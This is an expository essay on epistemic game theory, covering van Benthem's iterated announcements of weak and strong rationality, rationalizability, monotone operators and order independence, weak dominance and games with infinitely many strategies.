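WR is true at all nine worlds here, so announcing it deletes nothing, and the players can repeat it forever without learning anything. Action f comes close to strictly dominating d, scoring 3 to d's 2 in column a and 2 to d's 1 in column c, but the two tie in column b. E's action c does worse than a against d and worse than b against e, but it beats b against d and a against e, so neither strictly dominates it. Every other action of either player is the unique best response to some action of the opponent,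 so none of them is strictly dominated.

The best-response facts show why SR has more effect:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | B_E | – | – |
| e | – | B_A, B_E | – |
| f | B_A | B_E | B_A |

Row d contains no B_A, so d is never a best response for A. Column c contains no B_E, so c is never a best response for E. If both players announce SR together, the model shrinks as follows.

| Round | Where SR fails | Reason | Worlds left |
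|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row d and column c | d and c are never best responses | 4 |
| 2 | Column a | a was a best response only to d | 2 |
| 3 | Row f | f was a best response only to a and c | 1 |

The remaining world is (e, b), the game's only Nash equilibrium. At (f, a), both players can truthfully announce in round 1 that they are strongly rational, but the announcement makes E no longer strongly rational.

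### What mixtures change

WR and SR lead to the same outcome in this game if players may randomise. If E plays a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, E gets on average 1.2 against d, 1.2 against e and 1.6 against f, while c always gives 1. If A plays e with probability 0.2 and f with probability 0.8, A gets on average 2.4, 1.6 and 1.8 against a, b and c, while d gives 2, 1 and 1. Both c and d therefore do worse than a mixture whatever the opponent does, so deletion removes them first. Ordinary strict dominance then removes a, which gives E 0 and 1 against e and f, while b gives 2 and 2. Next it removes f, which gives A 1 against b, while e gives 4. This leaves (e, b), as SR did.

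The agreement depends on the exact payoffs. If E's payoff for c rises to 1.9 against both d and e, every row keeps its order, so SR still deletes c. But no mixture of a and b now beats c against both d and e, because it would have to put a probability above 0.63 on a to beat c against d, and above 0.95 on b to beat c against e.

A well-known result establishes when the two approaches must agree. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and their information. One of his lemmas, as restated by Trost in *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles*, shows that for a player who maximises expected payoff, an action is never a best choice, whatever the player believes, if and only if some mixture strictly dominates it. If a mixture beats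 c against every opposing action, it also beats c on average under any belief about the opponent, so at least one action in the mixture must be better than c under that belief. Conversely, if no mixture beats c against every opposing action, some belief makes c a best choice, though this direction is harder to prove.

Van Benthem guesses that, in rich enough models, Pearce's result works like a rule for swapping "for each alternative" and "there is a world", which is the step from WR to SR. For two players, the lemma allows the swap, but only if the alternatives include mixed strategies and probabilistic beliefs replace single worlds. SR as he defines it uses only single worlds.

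### Is repeated SR the same as rationalizability?

Van Benthem concludes that repeated announcement of SR is precisely Pearce's procedure of rationalizability. The two have the same outline, since both repeatedly delete actions that are never best responses. They differ over what a response is a response to. SR asks for one definite action of the opponent, while Pearce lets players spread their beliefs over several. A small game is enough to separate them:

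| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A 1, E 3 | A 1, E 0 | A 1, E 2 |
| e | A 1, E 0 | A 1, E 3 | A 1, E 2 |

A gets 1 whatever happens, so both of A's actions are always best responses. E's best response to d is a, and E's best response to e is b. SR_E therefore fails in column c, and one announcement reduces the six worlds to four, where the process stops. But c maximizes E's expected payoff when E's probability for d is between one third and two thirds, so rationalizability keeps c and all six profiles.

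We can plot each of E's actions as a point, with its payoff against d on one axis and its payoff against e on the other. Mixtures of a and b lie on the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The point for c, (2, 2), lies beyond that line, so no mixture dominates it.

The procedure that does match SR comes from Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), published in the same journal issue as Pearce's paper. Bernheim developed rationalizability independently and asked players to justify a choice by an endless chain of conjectures. E plays an action because of what E expects A to do, E explains A's expected action by what A expects E to do, and so on. In general, the conjectures are probabilistic. If every conjecture names a single action, Bernheim calls the choice point rationalizable. To find the point-rationalizable actions of a finite game, one repeatedly deletes every action that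 is not a best response to any combination of the opponents' remaining choices, and each round of deletion is exactly a round of joint SR.

Point-rationalizable actions are always rationalizable, because certainty about an opponent's action is a special case of a probabilistic belief. The small game shows that some rationalizable actions are not point-rationalizable. Bernheim calls point forecasts unrealistic and says he uses them for exposition. The identification with Pearce's procedure is therefore mistaken for the models in van Benthem's article, which leave out probabilities, but it is correct if beliefs are restricted to single actions.

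In a footnote to the article, van Benthem also compares a global version, which takes best responses from the original game, with a local version, which considers only the actions still left. He presents the global version as his own and links the local one to Bernheim. Apt, in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, instead attributes the global version to Bernheim and the local one to Pearce. Bernheim's definition supports Apt's attribution, since it uses the best responses of the original game at every stage.

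The mix-up does not affect the result in finite games. Apt shows that the global and local versions give the same result whenever every belief has a best response in the original game, which is always true when the game is finite. For SR, this is because any opposing action still in the table was also there in every earlier round. Its best responses in the original game were therefore justified in every round and cannot have been deleted, so the best remaining action against that action is as good as the best one in the whole game.

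| Game | Profiles left by repeated WR | By rationalizability | By repeated SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second game | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Small game with the safe action c | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Trost's game | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The game in the last row comes from Trost and also contains a safe action, which yields 2 whatever the opponent does. The player's two other actions yield 1, 3, 4 and 4, 1, 1 against the opponent's three actions. Neither strictly dominates the safe action, so WR keeps it. But playing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 yields expected payoffs of 2.2, 2.2 and 2.8, all above 2. A player who maximises expected payoff would therefore never choose the safe action, and SR correctly deletes it.

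In two-player games, rationalizability amounts to iterated deletion of actions strictly dominated by mixtures, as Bernheim notes. It therefore deletes at least as much as WR and at most as much as SR. With three or more players, a player may either treat the opponents' actions as independent, as Bernheim does, or allow them to be correlated. Independence leaves fewer beliefs that could justify an action, so more actions may be deleted.

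Players could announce full rationalizability by saying, "For some probabilities over the worlds I think possible, my action has the highest expected payoff." The earlier paper by Apt and Zvesper covers this case, since its result on announcements applies to global properties in general and it allows probabilistic beliefs. But the sizes of the payoffs then matter, so a table of best-response facts no longer contains everything the players need.

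SR has a use that does not depend on how people reason under uncertainty. Bernheim considers players who play a game repeatedly, each time choosing a best response to one definite combination of actions, the one the others played in the previous round. In a finite game, whatever actions they start with, these players eventually choose only point-rationalizable actions.

### How far the model shrinks

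SR is self-fulfilling on every finite full game model, because the worlds on a loop of best responses survive every announcement. But the limit may contain one profile or all of them, and need not include an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can betray the other or stay silent. In van Benthem's version, both get 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Betrayal is each player's best response whatever the other does, so the only world where both players are strongly rational is the one where both betray. Announcing once that both are strongly rational therefore reduces the four worlds to one. The players now have common knowledge of how the game will end, though both would have preferred the outcome where both stay silent.

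Battle of the Sexes is at the other extreme. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| c | A 2, E 1 | A 0, E 0 |
| d | A 0, E 0 | A 1, E 2 |

Both (c, a) and (d, b) are equilibria. Every row and every column contains one of them, so SR holds at all four worlds and announcing it deletes none of them. The players have common knowledge that they are strongly rational, but they may still end up at (c, b), alone in different places. At both equilibria, each player is playing a best response and has links to the same kinds of worlds. Van Benthem uses this symmetry to show that no sentence about knowledge and best responses can be true at one equilibrium and false at the other, so an announcement that selects one of them has to name an action.

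Some games shrink for a while and then stop at a loop. Van Benthem gives an example by its best-response facts alone:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | B_E | – | B_A |
| e | – | B_A | B_E |
| f | B_A | – | B_E |

Column b contains no B_E, so the first announcement of SR deletes it. Action e was A's best response only to b, so the second announcement deletes row e. The four remaining worlds form a loop: A's best response to a is f, E's best response to f is c, A's best response to c is d, and E's best response to d is a. Further announcements change nothing. None of the nine original worlds was an equilibrium, so repeating the announcement could not have led to one.

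Such a loop can survive even in a game with a unique equilibrium. In an example by Bernheim, each player has four actions, and the only equilibrium has both playing their second. Their first and third actions form a loop of best responses, so repeated SR eliminates only each player's fourth action and leaves nine of the sixteen profiles. This is not obviously bad for the players. The equilibrium gives each of them 3, while trying to guess whether the other will play the first or third action gives each 3.5 on average, if both guess equally well.

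SR keeps the loop because it requires only that the player could have had a good reason for the choice. In a finite two-player game, an action survives exactly when it starts an endless chain of actions, each a best response to the next.

### Information from outside

The Muddy Children could repeat their ignorance for ever without effect until their father said that at least one of them was dirty. Van Benthem suggests that games may need a similar push. An outsider announces that a certain profile will not occur, and SR then has something to work on. This game, similar to his example, behaves in that way:

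| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| d | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
| e | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 1 |

SR is true at all four worlds. The action e is a best response to a because it ties with d. Suppose an outsider truthfully announces that the players will not end up at (e, a). The only remaining world where A plays e is (e, b), where d would be better, so A can no longer think e is a best response. Announcing SR therefore deletes (e, b). E then has no reason to play b, so a second announcement of SR deletes (d, b). This leaves (d, a), the only equilibrium.

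Unlike the players' own statements, the outsider's statement deletes a single cell. This leaves a gap in the table, and SR may be self-refuting on a table with a gap. In matching pennies, all four worlds form one loop, which the outsider breaks by ruling out any one of them. Repeated announcements of SR then delete the other three one at a time. In Battle of the Sexes, the effect depends on which world the outsider rules out. Ruling out one equilibrium leads the players to the other, while ruling out (c, b) has no further effect.

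With enough outside help, players can reach any equilibrium that the announcer can describe. Van Benthem remarks that the art lies in finding plausible announcements. When an outsider selects the equilibrium, most of the explanation of why the players reach it has to come from what the outsider knows and why the players believe the outsider.

### Announcing a possible equilibrium

Players who have settled on an equilibrium can say something stronger than SR. Neither knows that they are in an equilibrium, but each thinks it possible. Writing NE for "both players are playing best responses", van Benthem lets them announce:

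⟨E⟩NE ∧ ⟨A⟩NE.

With two players, the announced statement is true at a world if its row and column each contain an equilibrium. Announcing it once deletes every other world. All the equilibria remain, so the statement is still true at every remaining world, and repeating it changes nothing.

The effect can be large. In Bernheim's game it reduces sixteen worlds to one, whereas SR leaves nine. In the game that needed an outsider, it leads directly to (d, a). But in Battle of the Sexes it deletes nothing, because (c, b) shares its row with one equilibrium and its column with the other, so each player may have chosen their part of a different equilibrium. Bernheim illustrates this problem with Thomas Schelling's story of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a local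 and a tourist who know this about each other have no obvious place to go.

In games without an equilibrium, such as matching pennies, nobody can truthfully make this announcement. Even in games with an equilibrium, rationality alone does not entitle players to make it. Bernheim argues that expecting a Nash equilibrium rests on psychological assumptions, which may be plausible in one game and not in another. The announcement adds such an assumption to the assumption that the players are rational.

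### When players say more than they need to

The conversation can also continue after statements of rationality have run out, if the players really talk and say whatever they know. Van Benthem gives an example with four actions each, where the actual world is in the top left corner:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | B_A | B_E |
| 2 | – | – | B_E | B_A |
| 3 | B_A, B_E | – | – | – |
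| 4 | – | B_A, B_E | – | – |

Every row contains a B_A and every column a B_E, so SR is true throughout and deletes nothing. But E, who has chosen column 1, knows that in each of its worlds either both players are playing best responses or neither is, and announces knowing this. E would also know this in column 2 but not in columns 3 and 4, so the announcement deletes columns 3 and 4. A, who has chosen row 1, now has only two worlds to consider, and neither player is playing a best response in either of them. A announces this, which deletes rows 3 and 4.

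Four worlds remain. SR was true in every world at the start, but it is false in all four of these, where it is common knowledge that both players have chosen badly. The language cannot distinguish the four worlds, so the players have nothing more to tell each other about best responses.

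## When the order of announcements matters

In a finite game, every series of announcements ends, but it is harder to establish whether the end point depends on who speaks when. A and E might announce their rationality together in every round, or they might take turns, with either going first. They only imagine this conversation, so each could imagine a different order. If those orders led to different models, A and E would disagree about which outcomes were left.

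In a finite game, neither SR nor WR can lead to this disagreement. But another common requirement, that players avoid weakly dominated actions, can lead to it in a game with only four outcomes.

### Monotone operators and greatest fixed points

Announcing a statement φ turns one set of worlds into another. If X is the set of worlds still present in a model M, the announcement leaves

F(X) = {s in X : M|X, s ⊨ φ}.

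F is an operator, a rule that assigns a set to every set. We find the announcement limit by applying F to the set of all worlds, then to the result, and so on. F is monotone if F(X) ⊆ F(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y, which means that a world that survives the announcement in a small model also survives it in every larger one. A fixed point of F is a set that F maps to itself, so announcing φ there deletes no worlds.

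Battle of the Sexes has four worlds, which form sixteen sets. Seven of these sets are fixed points, meaning that they stay the same when both players announce SR: the empty set, each equilibrium alone, both equilibria, both equilibria with either one of the other two worlds, and the full set. The other nine shrink. SR deletes (c, b) from {(c, a), (c, b)}, for instance, because b is a best response for E only at (d, b), which is missing. The full set contains the other six fixed points, so it is the greatest fixed point. It is also the announcement limit.

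Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem guarantees this pattern. Every monotone operator F has a greatest fixed point, which we can reach by applying F repeatedly, starting from the full set. This fixed point is also the union of all self-supporting sets, meaning sets X with X ⊆ F(X).

To prove this for a finite model, let X be self-supporting, and suppose that X lies inside the current stage Y, as it does at the start. By monotonicity, F(X) lies inside F(Y), so X also lies inside F(Y). The repetition therefore never deletes a world of X. It ends at a fixed point, which is itself self-supporting and contains every other self-supporting set.

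Nearly the same argument shows that order is irrelevant. *Dominance rationality* (Hillas and Samet, 2020) uses it for one kind of deletion, but it works for any such monotone operator. The players may delete worlds in any order, one at a time or in groups, provided they delete only worlds where φ is false at that moment and stop only when φ is true everywhere. As long as the current set contains the greatest fixed point, φ is true at every world in that fixed point, so the players may not delete any of those worlds. The final set therefore contains the greatest fixed point. Since the final set is itself a fixed point, it contains no other worlds.

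### Statements about what players think possible

SR is a statement of the form "i thinks it possible that i's action is a best response". Van Benthem proves that a statement gives a monotone operator if it contains only basic facts, negated basic facts, "and", "or" and "thinks it possible". Suppose such a statement is true at a world s, and we add worlds to the model. The basic facts at s stay the same. If ⟨i⟩ψ ("i thinks ψ possible") was true at s, then i could not tell s apart from some world t where ψ was true. The world t is still there, and by the same reasoning ψ is still true at t, so ⟨i⟩ψ is still true at s. By contrast, adding a single world can make "i knows that φ" false.

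It follows that A and E reach the same limit whether they announce SR together or in turn. An announcement of SR by E alone deletes only worlds where the joint statement is false, so taking turns meets the first condition. It meets the second if they continue until neither announcement deletes anything. In the game that separated SR from WR, for example, joint announcements reduce the number of worlds from 9 to 4, 2 and then 1. If E begins, the numbers are 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and if A begins they are 9, 6, 2 and 1. All three schedules end at (e, b).

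Van Benthem's own proof compresses a round in which E speaks before A into a single statement:

⟨E⟩B_E ∧ ⟨A⟩(B_A ∧ ⟨E⟩B_E).

According to the second half, A can justify the current action by a world that has survived E's announcement. This statement implies joint SR, and two rounds of joint SR imply it. Since all these statements give monotone operators, both schedules end with the same worlds.

Monotonicity also settles how the limits of SR and WR compare. SR implies WR in every game model, so one round of SR deletes at least as much as one round of WR. But after that round the players may be in different models, and the implication only compares the two statements within one model. Suppose that after some number of rounds the SR worlds, X, lie inside the WR worlds, Y. A world that satisfies SR in X also satisfies it in the larger set Y, and therefore satisfies WR in Y. So X still lies inside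 Y after the next round, and

#(SR, M) ⊆ #(WR, M).

*Relative Strength of Strategy Elimination Procedures* (Apt 2007) states the general rule for finite cases. If one operator always deletes everything that the other deletes from the same set, and at least one of the two is monotone, then the limit of the first is contained in the limit of the second.

WR needs a separate argument for order independence because van Benthem's version isn't monotone: it compares an action only with those still left. Apt's *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) shows that a weaker property is enough. Apt calls a form of dominance hereditary if a dominated action stays dominated when players delete other dominated actions. Monotonicity would require the action to stay dominated in every smaller table, including tables that no permitted deletion could produce.

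In a finite game, strict dominance is hereditary, meaning that a dominated action stays dominated when the players delete other dominated actions. This holds because some undominated action always dominates it, and the players have no reason to delete that undominated action. Suppose two schedules delete different dominated actions from the same table. By heredity, each schedule can then delete the dominated actions that remain, and both arrive at the same smaller table. Apt completes the proof with a lemma that M. H. A. Newman published in 1942. By this lemma, if any two steps from the same starting point can lead back to a common point, and no series of steps goes on forever, then all series from that starting point end in the same place. Itzhak Gilboa, Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel had already proved the result for strict dominance in 1990 by a different method.

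### A stronger statement with a separate limit

Without monotonicity, a stronger statement can end up with worlds that a weaker one deletes. Van Benthem's example has one agent, who cannot tell three worlds apart:

| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | true |

The stronger statement is φ = p ∧ (⟨⟩¬p → ⟨⟩q), which means "p is true, and if you think p may be false, you think q may be true". The weaker one is ψ = φ ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q), which is also true wherever p and q are both false.

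In the full model φ is true only at world 1, where the agent thinks p may be false but thinks q is possible because of world 3. Announcing φ once leaves only world 1. The agent now knows p, so the condition "if you think p may be false" no longer applies, and φ remains true. The limit of φ is therefore {1}.

Announcing ψ first leaves {1, 2}. World 3 is gone, so at world 1 the agent still thinks p may be false but no longer thinks q is possible. This makes ψ false at world 1, and the next announcement leaves {2}, where ψ stays true. So although φ implies ψ in every model, their limits have no world in common.

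The conditional in φ is equivalent to "you know p, or you think q possible", even though φ does not contain the word "knows". World 1 therefore satisfies φ on its own, stops satisfying it when we add world 2, and satisfies it again when we add world 3.

Van Benthem chose these statements for the purpose, but established solution procedures can behave in a similar way. Apt gives this game:

| | x | y | z |
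|---|---|---|---|
| k | A 2, E 1 | A 0, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
| l | A 0, E 1 | A 2, E 1 | A 1, E 0 |
| m | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 0 |
| n | A 1, E 0 | A 0, E 1 | A 0, E 0 |

Suppose that in each round both players delete every action that another single action weakly dominates. They first delete n, which k weakly dominates, and z, which x weakly dominates. They then delete y, because x does equally well against k and l and better against m. A's best action against x is k, so l and m are deleted too, leaving only (k, x).

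The rule becomes stricter if mixtures count as well. Choosing k or l with equal probability gives A an average of 1 in every column, while m gives 1, 1 and 0, so m disappears in the first round, together with n and z. But m was the only remaining row that could have given E a reason to prefer x to y. Without it, no further deletions follow and four profiles remain, which is more than the rule without mixtures leaves, even though the stricter rule deletes more in the first round.

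### The Muddy Children, one at a time

Van Benthem also uses the Muddy Children to show that order can matter. The actual world is DDC, and the father's statement has left seven worlds. If all three children answer together, two rounds leave only DDC. Suppose instead that they speak in turn. Child 1 says "I don't know", which deletes DCC, the one world where child 1 would have known. Child 2, who could not tell DDC from DCC, now knows and says so. This leaves DDC and CDC. Child 3 knows too, but child 1 cannot tell these two worlds apart, and nothing more the children say about what they know will help child 1 do so.

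Van Benthem attributes the difference to the form of the ignorance statement, which "though existential, involves a negation". He argues that when the children speak in turn, the combined statement therefore contains a "knows", so its operator is not monotone.

The explanation does not fit the statement. If dᵢ means that child i is dirty, "I don't know whether I am dirty" is

⟨i⟩dᵢ ∧ ⟨i⟩¬dᵢ.

The negation applies only to a basic fact, which van Benthem's theorem allows. He even remarks, just after proving the theorem, that the children's statements have the required form. Combining two of them in sequence does not introduce a "knows" either. If I₁ is child 1's statement, then child 1 and child 2 together say

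I₁ ∧ ⟨2⟩(I₁ ∧ d₂) ∧ ⟨2⟩(I₁ ∧ ¬d₂).

So if the children do nothing but profess ignorance, the order should make no difference, and a direct count confirms this.

| Stage | Truthful answers in turn at DDC | "I don't know", in turn |
|---|---|---|
| After the father speaks | 7 worlds | 7 worlds |
| After child 1 | 6 worlds | 6 worlds |
| After child 2 | 2 worlds: DDC, CDC | 4 worlds |
| After child 3 | 2 worlds: DDC, CDC | 0 worlds |

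Joint announcements of ignorance also eliminate every world, leaving first 4 worlds, then 1, then none. The order effect in the puzzle appears only because child 2 switches from saying "I don't know" to saying "I know". "I know" can become true as the model shrinks, and it is not a statement about what child 2 thinks possible. Which child can say it first depends on the speaking order.

### Weak dominance

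A player who avoids weakly dominated actions can say: "For each alternative, I know that my action is at least as good, or I think it possible that my action is better." The alternatives here are all the actions of the original game. This statement contains a "knows" that SR does not, and a small game is enough to show its effect:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | A 1, E 1 | A 1, E 1 |
| D | A 1, E 1 | A 0, E 0 |

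U weakly dominates D for A, because U does as well as D against L and better against R. Similarly, L weakly dominates R for E.

| Who speaks | What the first announcement deletes | Profiles left |
|---|---|---|
| A first | D | (U, L), (U, R) |
| E first | R | (U, L), (D, L) |
| Both together | D and R | (U, L) |

If A speaks first, only U remains for A, and L and R both give E a payoff of 1. E can then truthfully claim to be rational whichever action E has chosen, so E's announcement deletes nothing. If E speaks first, A's announcement deletes nothing for the same reason. A can therefore truthfully claim to be rational at (D, L) after E has spoken, but not before.

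D is a worse choice only if E plays R, so once E has ruled out R, there is no reason to reject D. Strict dominance does not have this problem, because an action that is worse against every action the opponent might take is also worse against whichever of those actions remain.

Samuelson identified this problem before van Benthem's programme began, in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* (a 1991 discussion paper, published as a journal article in 1992). He observed that players reject some actions while allowing for everything the opponent could do, then become certain that the opponent will not do some of the things that led to those rejections. The usual reason for avoiding weakly dominated actions is that one cannot be entirely sure what the opponent will do, so common knowledge that everyone avoids them can undermine that reason.

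The order of announcements can affect which payoffs remain possible. Every outcome that survives in the small game pays both players 1, but if A gets 5 instead of 1 at (U, R), the deletions stay the same and A can hope for 5 only by speaking first. Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (2004) covers a restricted version of weak dominance that excludes such cases. It allows a player's action to be deleted only if, wherever that player is indifferent between it and the action that dominates it, everyone else is too. If players also merge actions that give everyone the same payoffs, all orders lead to the same game up to the names of the actions. The original payoffs meet this condition, but changing the 1 to 5 breaks it, because when A plays U, E is indifferent between L and R but A is not.

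The players can also simply fix a schedule. Apt and Zvesper show that in finite games, if all players speak at once in every round, announcing this kind of rationality gives the same result as the usual iterated deletion of weakly dominated actions. They do not need monotonicity for this, because the two procedures match round by round. But the players then have to agree on the schedule as well as on what it means to be rational. (Players who merely make worlds less plausible, without deleting them, keep R in mind as a reason to avoid D.)

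### What common belief in rationality implies

Epistemic game theorists usually justify a procedure for eliminating actions by proving that players who commonly believe in one another's rationality will choose only actions that survive it. Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, prove a general theorem of this kind, in which each player may have a different standard for acceptable actions. Under a monotonic standard, an acceptable action stays acceptable when opponents have more choices. The monotonic standards here always compare an action with all of the player's original actions.

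According to the theorem, if every standard is monotonic, players who are rational and commonly believe that they all are will choose only actions that survive the iterated deletion of unacceptable ones. The players' actual rationality is a separate condition because beliefs, unlike knowledge, may be false. Rationality combined with common belief in it is known as true common belief. The theorem holds for every model of the players' beliefs and for both finite and infinite games.

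To prove it, Apt and Zvesper consider the set of worlds where rationality is true and commonly believed. At any world in this set, a player considers possible only worlds that are also in the set. The player's action is acceptable against the opposing choices at the worlds the player considers possible, so by monotonicity it is also acceptable against all the opposing choices that occur anywhere in the set. The actions chosen in the set therefore support one another, and by Tarski's theorem they lie in the greatest fixed point, which is what remains after the deletion.

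The theorem applies directly to the global versions of strict dominance and best response. It also yields the familiar result about ordinary strict dominance, even though that notion is not monotone. A best response to a definite opposing choice is never strictly dominated. Every strategy that survives the best-response procedure therefore also survives iterated strict dominance, by the same kind of comparison that showed the SR limit is contained in the WR limit.

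Witzel, Apt and Zvesper (2009), in *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies*, apply monotonicity to games where players at first know only their own preferences and can reveal them only within certain groups. In one of their examples, player 1 has a strictly dominated action, which leads player 2 to drop an action, and player 3 would then drop one in response. If the three can talk only in pairs, player 3 never learns that player 2 knows player 1's preferences, and so drops nothing. When communication is limited, players may keep extra actions, but they never drop one that would survive if everyone heard everything.

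For weak dominance, the theorem fails, even in games where the order of announcements makes no difference. Hillas and Samet give this example:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | A 2, E 1 | A 3, E 0 |
| D | A 2, E 0 | A 2, E 1 |

U weakly dominates D, and once D is eliminated, L is better than R. The announcements end at (U, L) whoever speaks first. But A may play D even when both players' rationality is common knowledge. This can happen in a model with only two worlds, (U, L) and (D, L), where A knows which is actual and E does not. At (D, L), A knows that E is playing L, so D is as good as U. E considers both U and D possible, and L is better than R against U. Both players are therefore rational at both worlds, which makes their rationality common knowledge. The step from what A considers possible to a larger set fails, because D would be unacceptable if that set included R.

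The converse part of Apt and Zvesper's result does not require monotonicity. For any standards of rationality, there is a model in which players with common knowledge of rationality choose exactly the actions that survive. With weak dominance, other models allow additional actions, so the outcome depends on what the players know.

Samuelson uses the standard definition of common knowledge, but he asks more of players who avoid weakly dominated actions. They must also regard every undominated action as a live choice. In the game above, common knowledge of this requirement leads to a contradiction. If A can rule out R, both U and D are live for A. E must then allow for both, which makes R live, so A cannot rule it out. But if A cannot rule out R, only U is live for A, so only L is live for E, and A can rule out R. In the earlier game, his requirement has two solutions when the players know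 each other's live choices: U against L or R, and L against U or D. These are the outcomes when A or E speaks first. When they speak together, the outcome is U against L alone, which is not a solution because A would then have no reason to exclude D.

### Deleting profiles instead of actions

Hillas and Samet avoid the contradiction by requiring only that the action a player chooses be undominated given what the player knows. To find out what can happen when this is common knowledge, they delete single profiles instead of whole actions. They call a profile a flaw if some player has an alternative that is strictly better at that profile and weakly dominates the player's action, given the opposing choices still compatible with that action. They credit the idea to Robert Stalnaker, who introduced it in 1994 for dominance by mixtures.

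In their game, (D, R) is a flaw because A would do better with U when E plays R, but (D, L) is not, because U and D tie for A when E plays L. Deleting (D, R) leaves A playing U whenever E plays R. E would then do better with L, so (U, R) also becomes a flaw. This leaves (U, L) and (D, L), the same two profiles that remain in the model where A may play D.

A flaw that is still in the set remains a flaw when other profiles are deleted, because the alternative is still better at that profile and at least as good at the others. The operator is therefore monotone, and every order of deletion gives the same result. Hillas and Samet prove that the surviving profiles are exactly those that can occur when it is common knowledge that nobody plays a weakly dominated action.

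| Game | Profiles left by strict dominance | By deleting flaws | By weak dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, with equal payoffs | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2, depending on the schedule |
| Hillas and Samet's game | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If dominance means dominance by a single action, we can express the absence of a flaw for player i in the language of announcements: "For each alternative, my action is at least as good here, or I think it possible that my action is better." The earlier statement for weak dominance began "I know that my action is at least as good", and removing "I know" makes the statement monotone. But players often cannot truthfully announce the new statement, because they don't know whether it is true. At (D, L) in the full game model, A cannot rule out (D, R), which is a flaw, and so does not know that the current profile is free of flaws. If A announces only what A knows, the announcement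 deletes all of row D, and the order of speaking can matter again. To reach the result that does not depend on order, the announcement would have to come from someone who can see both players' choices.

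## Games with infinitely many strategies

In a finite game, the announcements have to stop deleting worlds eventually because there are only finitely many. In an infinite game, the deletions can go on forever, so "announce until nothing changes" needs a definition that covers the case where there is no last round.

A simple game shows the problem. A and E each name a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). A player gets 1 for naming exactly one more than the other player, and 0 otherwise.

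### Naming one more than the other

The best response to any number n is n + 1. Players cannot name a number below 0, so 0 is never a best response, and a joint announcement of SR deletes every world where either player names it. The number 1 is a best response only to 0, so the next announcement deletes 1, and the one after that deletes 2.

| Joint announcements of SR | Numbers left for each player |
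|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, … |
| k | k, k + 1, k + 2, … |
| All finite rounds | None |

Infinitely many worlds remain after any finite number of rounds, but no world survives every round. If A has named 5 and E has named 3, both can truthfully announce SR three times. E cannot do so a fourth time, because 2, which was E's only reason for naming 3, has been eliminated by then. SR eventually becomes false at every other world too. SR is therefore self-refuting in this game, although it is self-fulfilling in every finite full game model.

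The number game lacks the loops of best responses that keep some worlds from being eliminated in finite games. If both players start at 0, A switches to 1, E answers with 2, A answers with 3, and they never return to an earlier world, as in van Benthem's infinite grid. Nothing survives because the justification for each number traces back to 0, which is not a best response to any number. For example, 5 is a best response to 4, 4 to 3, and so on down to 0.

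Announcing WR removes no worlds. For any two numbers, there are opposing numbers against which both pay 0, so neither strictly dominates the other. WR therefore stays true at every world, whereas repeatedly announcing SR eliminates all of them.

Allowing randomised strategies would bring the two closer together. A player who names each positive number k with probability 1/2ᵏ has some chance of winning against every opposing number, so this mixture strictly dominates 0. Once 0 is deleted, a similar mixture dominates 1, and the deletions continue as they do under SR. The mixture has to include infinitely many numbers because a finite mixture, like 0 itself, has a payoff of 0 against large enough opposing numbers.

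### Continuing after all the finite rounds

Van Benthem's definition of the announcement limit already covers infinite models. Ordinals number the stages of repeated announcement. After stages 0, 1, 2, … comes stage ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. No single announcement leads to stage ω, so it consists of the worlds that survived every earlier round. Announcing the statement again leads to stage ω + 1, then ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes stage ω + ω.

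The process always ends, because every announcement that changes the model deletes at least one world, and no set has enough worlds to lose one at every ordinal stage.

In the number game, nothing is left at stage ω. Apt gives a game in which one world is left at ω and the next announcement deletes it. Each player names a natural number or chooses an extra action, −1:

| | E names n | E chooses −1 |
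|---|---|---|
| A names m | A gets n + 1 if m = n + 1, otherwise 0; E gets m if n = m, otherwise 0 | A m, E m |
| A chooses −1 | A n + 1, E n | A 0, E −1 |

Against any number, −1 gives the same payoff as the best number. Against −1 there is no best response, because a larger number always gives a higher payoff. A's 0 is never a best response, so the first announcement of SR deletes it. Without A's 0, E has no reason to name 0, so E's 0 is deleted next, followed by A's 1, E's 1 and so on. After all the finite rounds, only (−1, −1) is left. Each player's −1 was a best response only to numbers, which have all been deleted, so the announcement at stage ω deletes this world too.

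A and E could truthfully announce SR at (−1, −1) in every finite round. If the announcements stopped at ω with this world as the solution, each player would know exactly what the other was doing and could do better by naming any positive number. The players would therefore not be rational in the resulting model, even though infinitely many true announcements of rationality had led to it.

Barton Lipman had constructed a more complicated game with this property in 1994, using mixed strategies as beliefs. Chen, Long and Luo report in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (2007) that Lipman showed that a countably infinite series of deletions can leave actions that common knowledge of rationality excludes, and that continuing to delete for as long as necessary removes the discrepancy. Apt concedes that reasoning of this length can be baffling when attributed to rational agents, but sees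 no reason to restrict game theory to finite methods when mathematical logic uses both finite and infinite ones.

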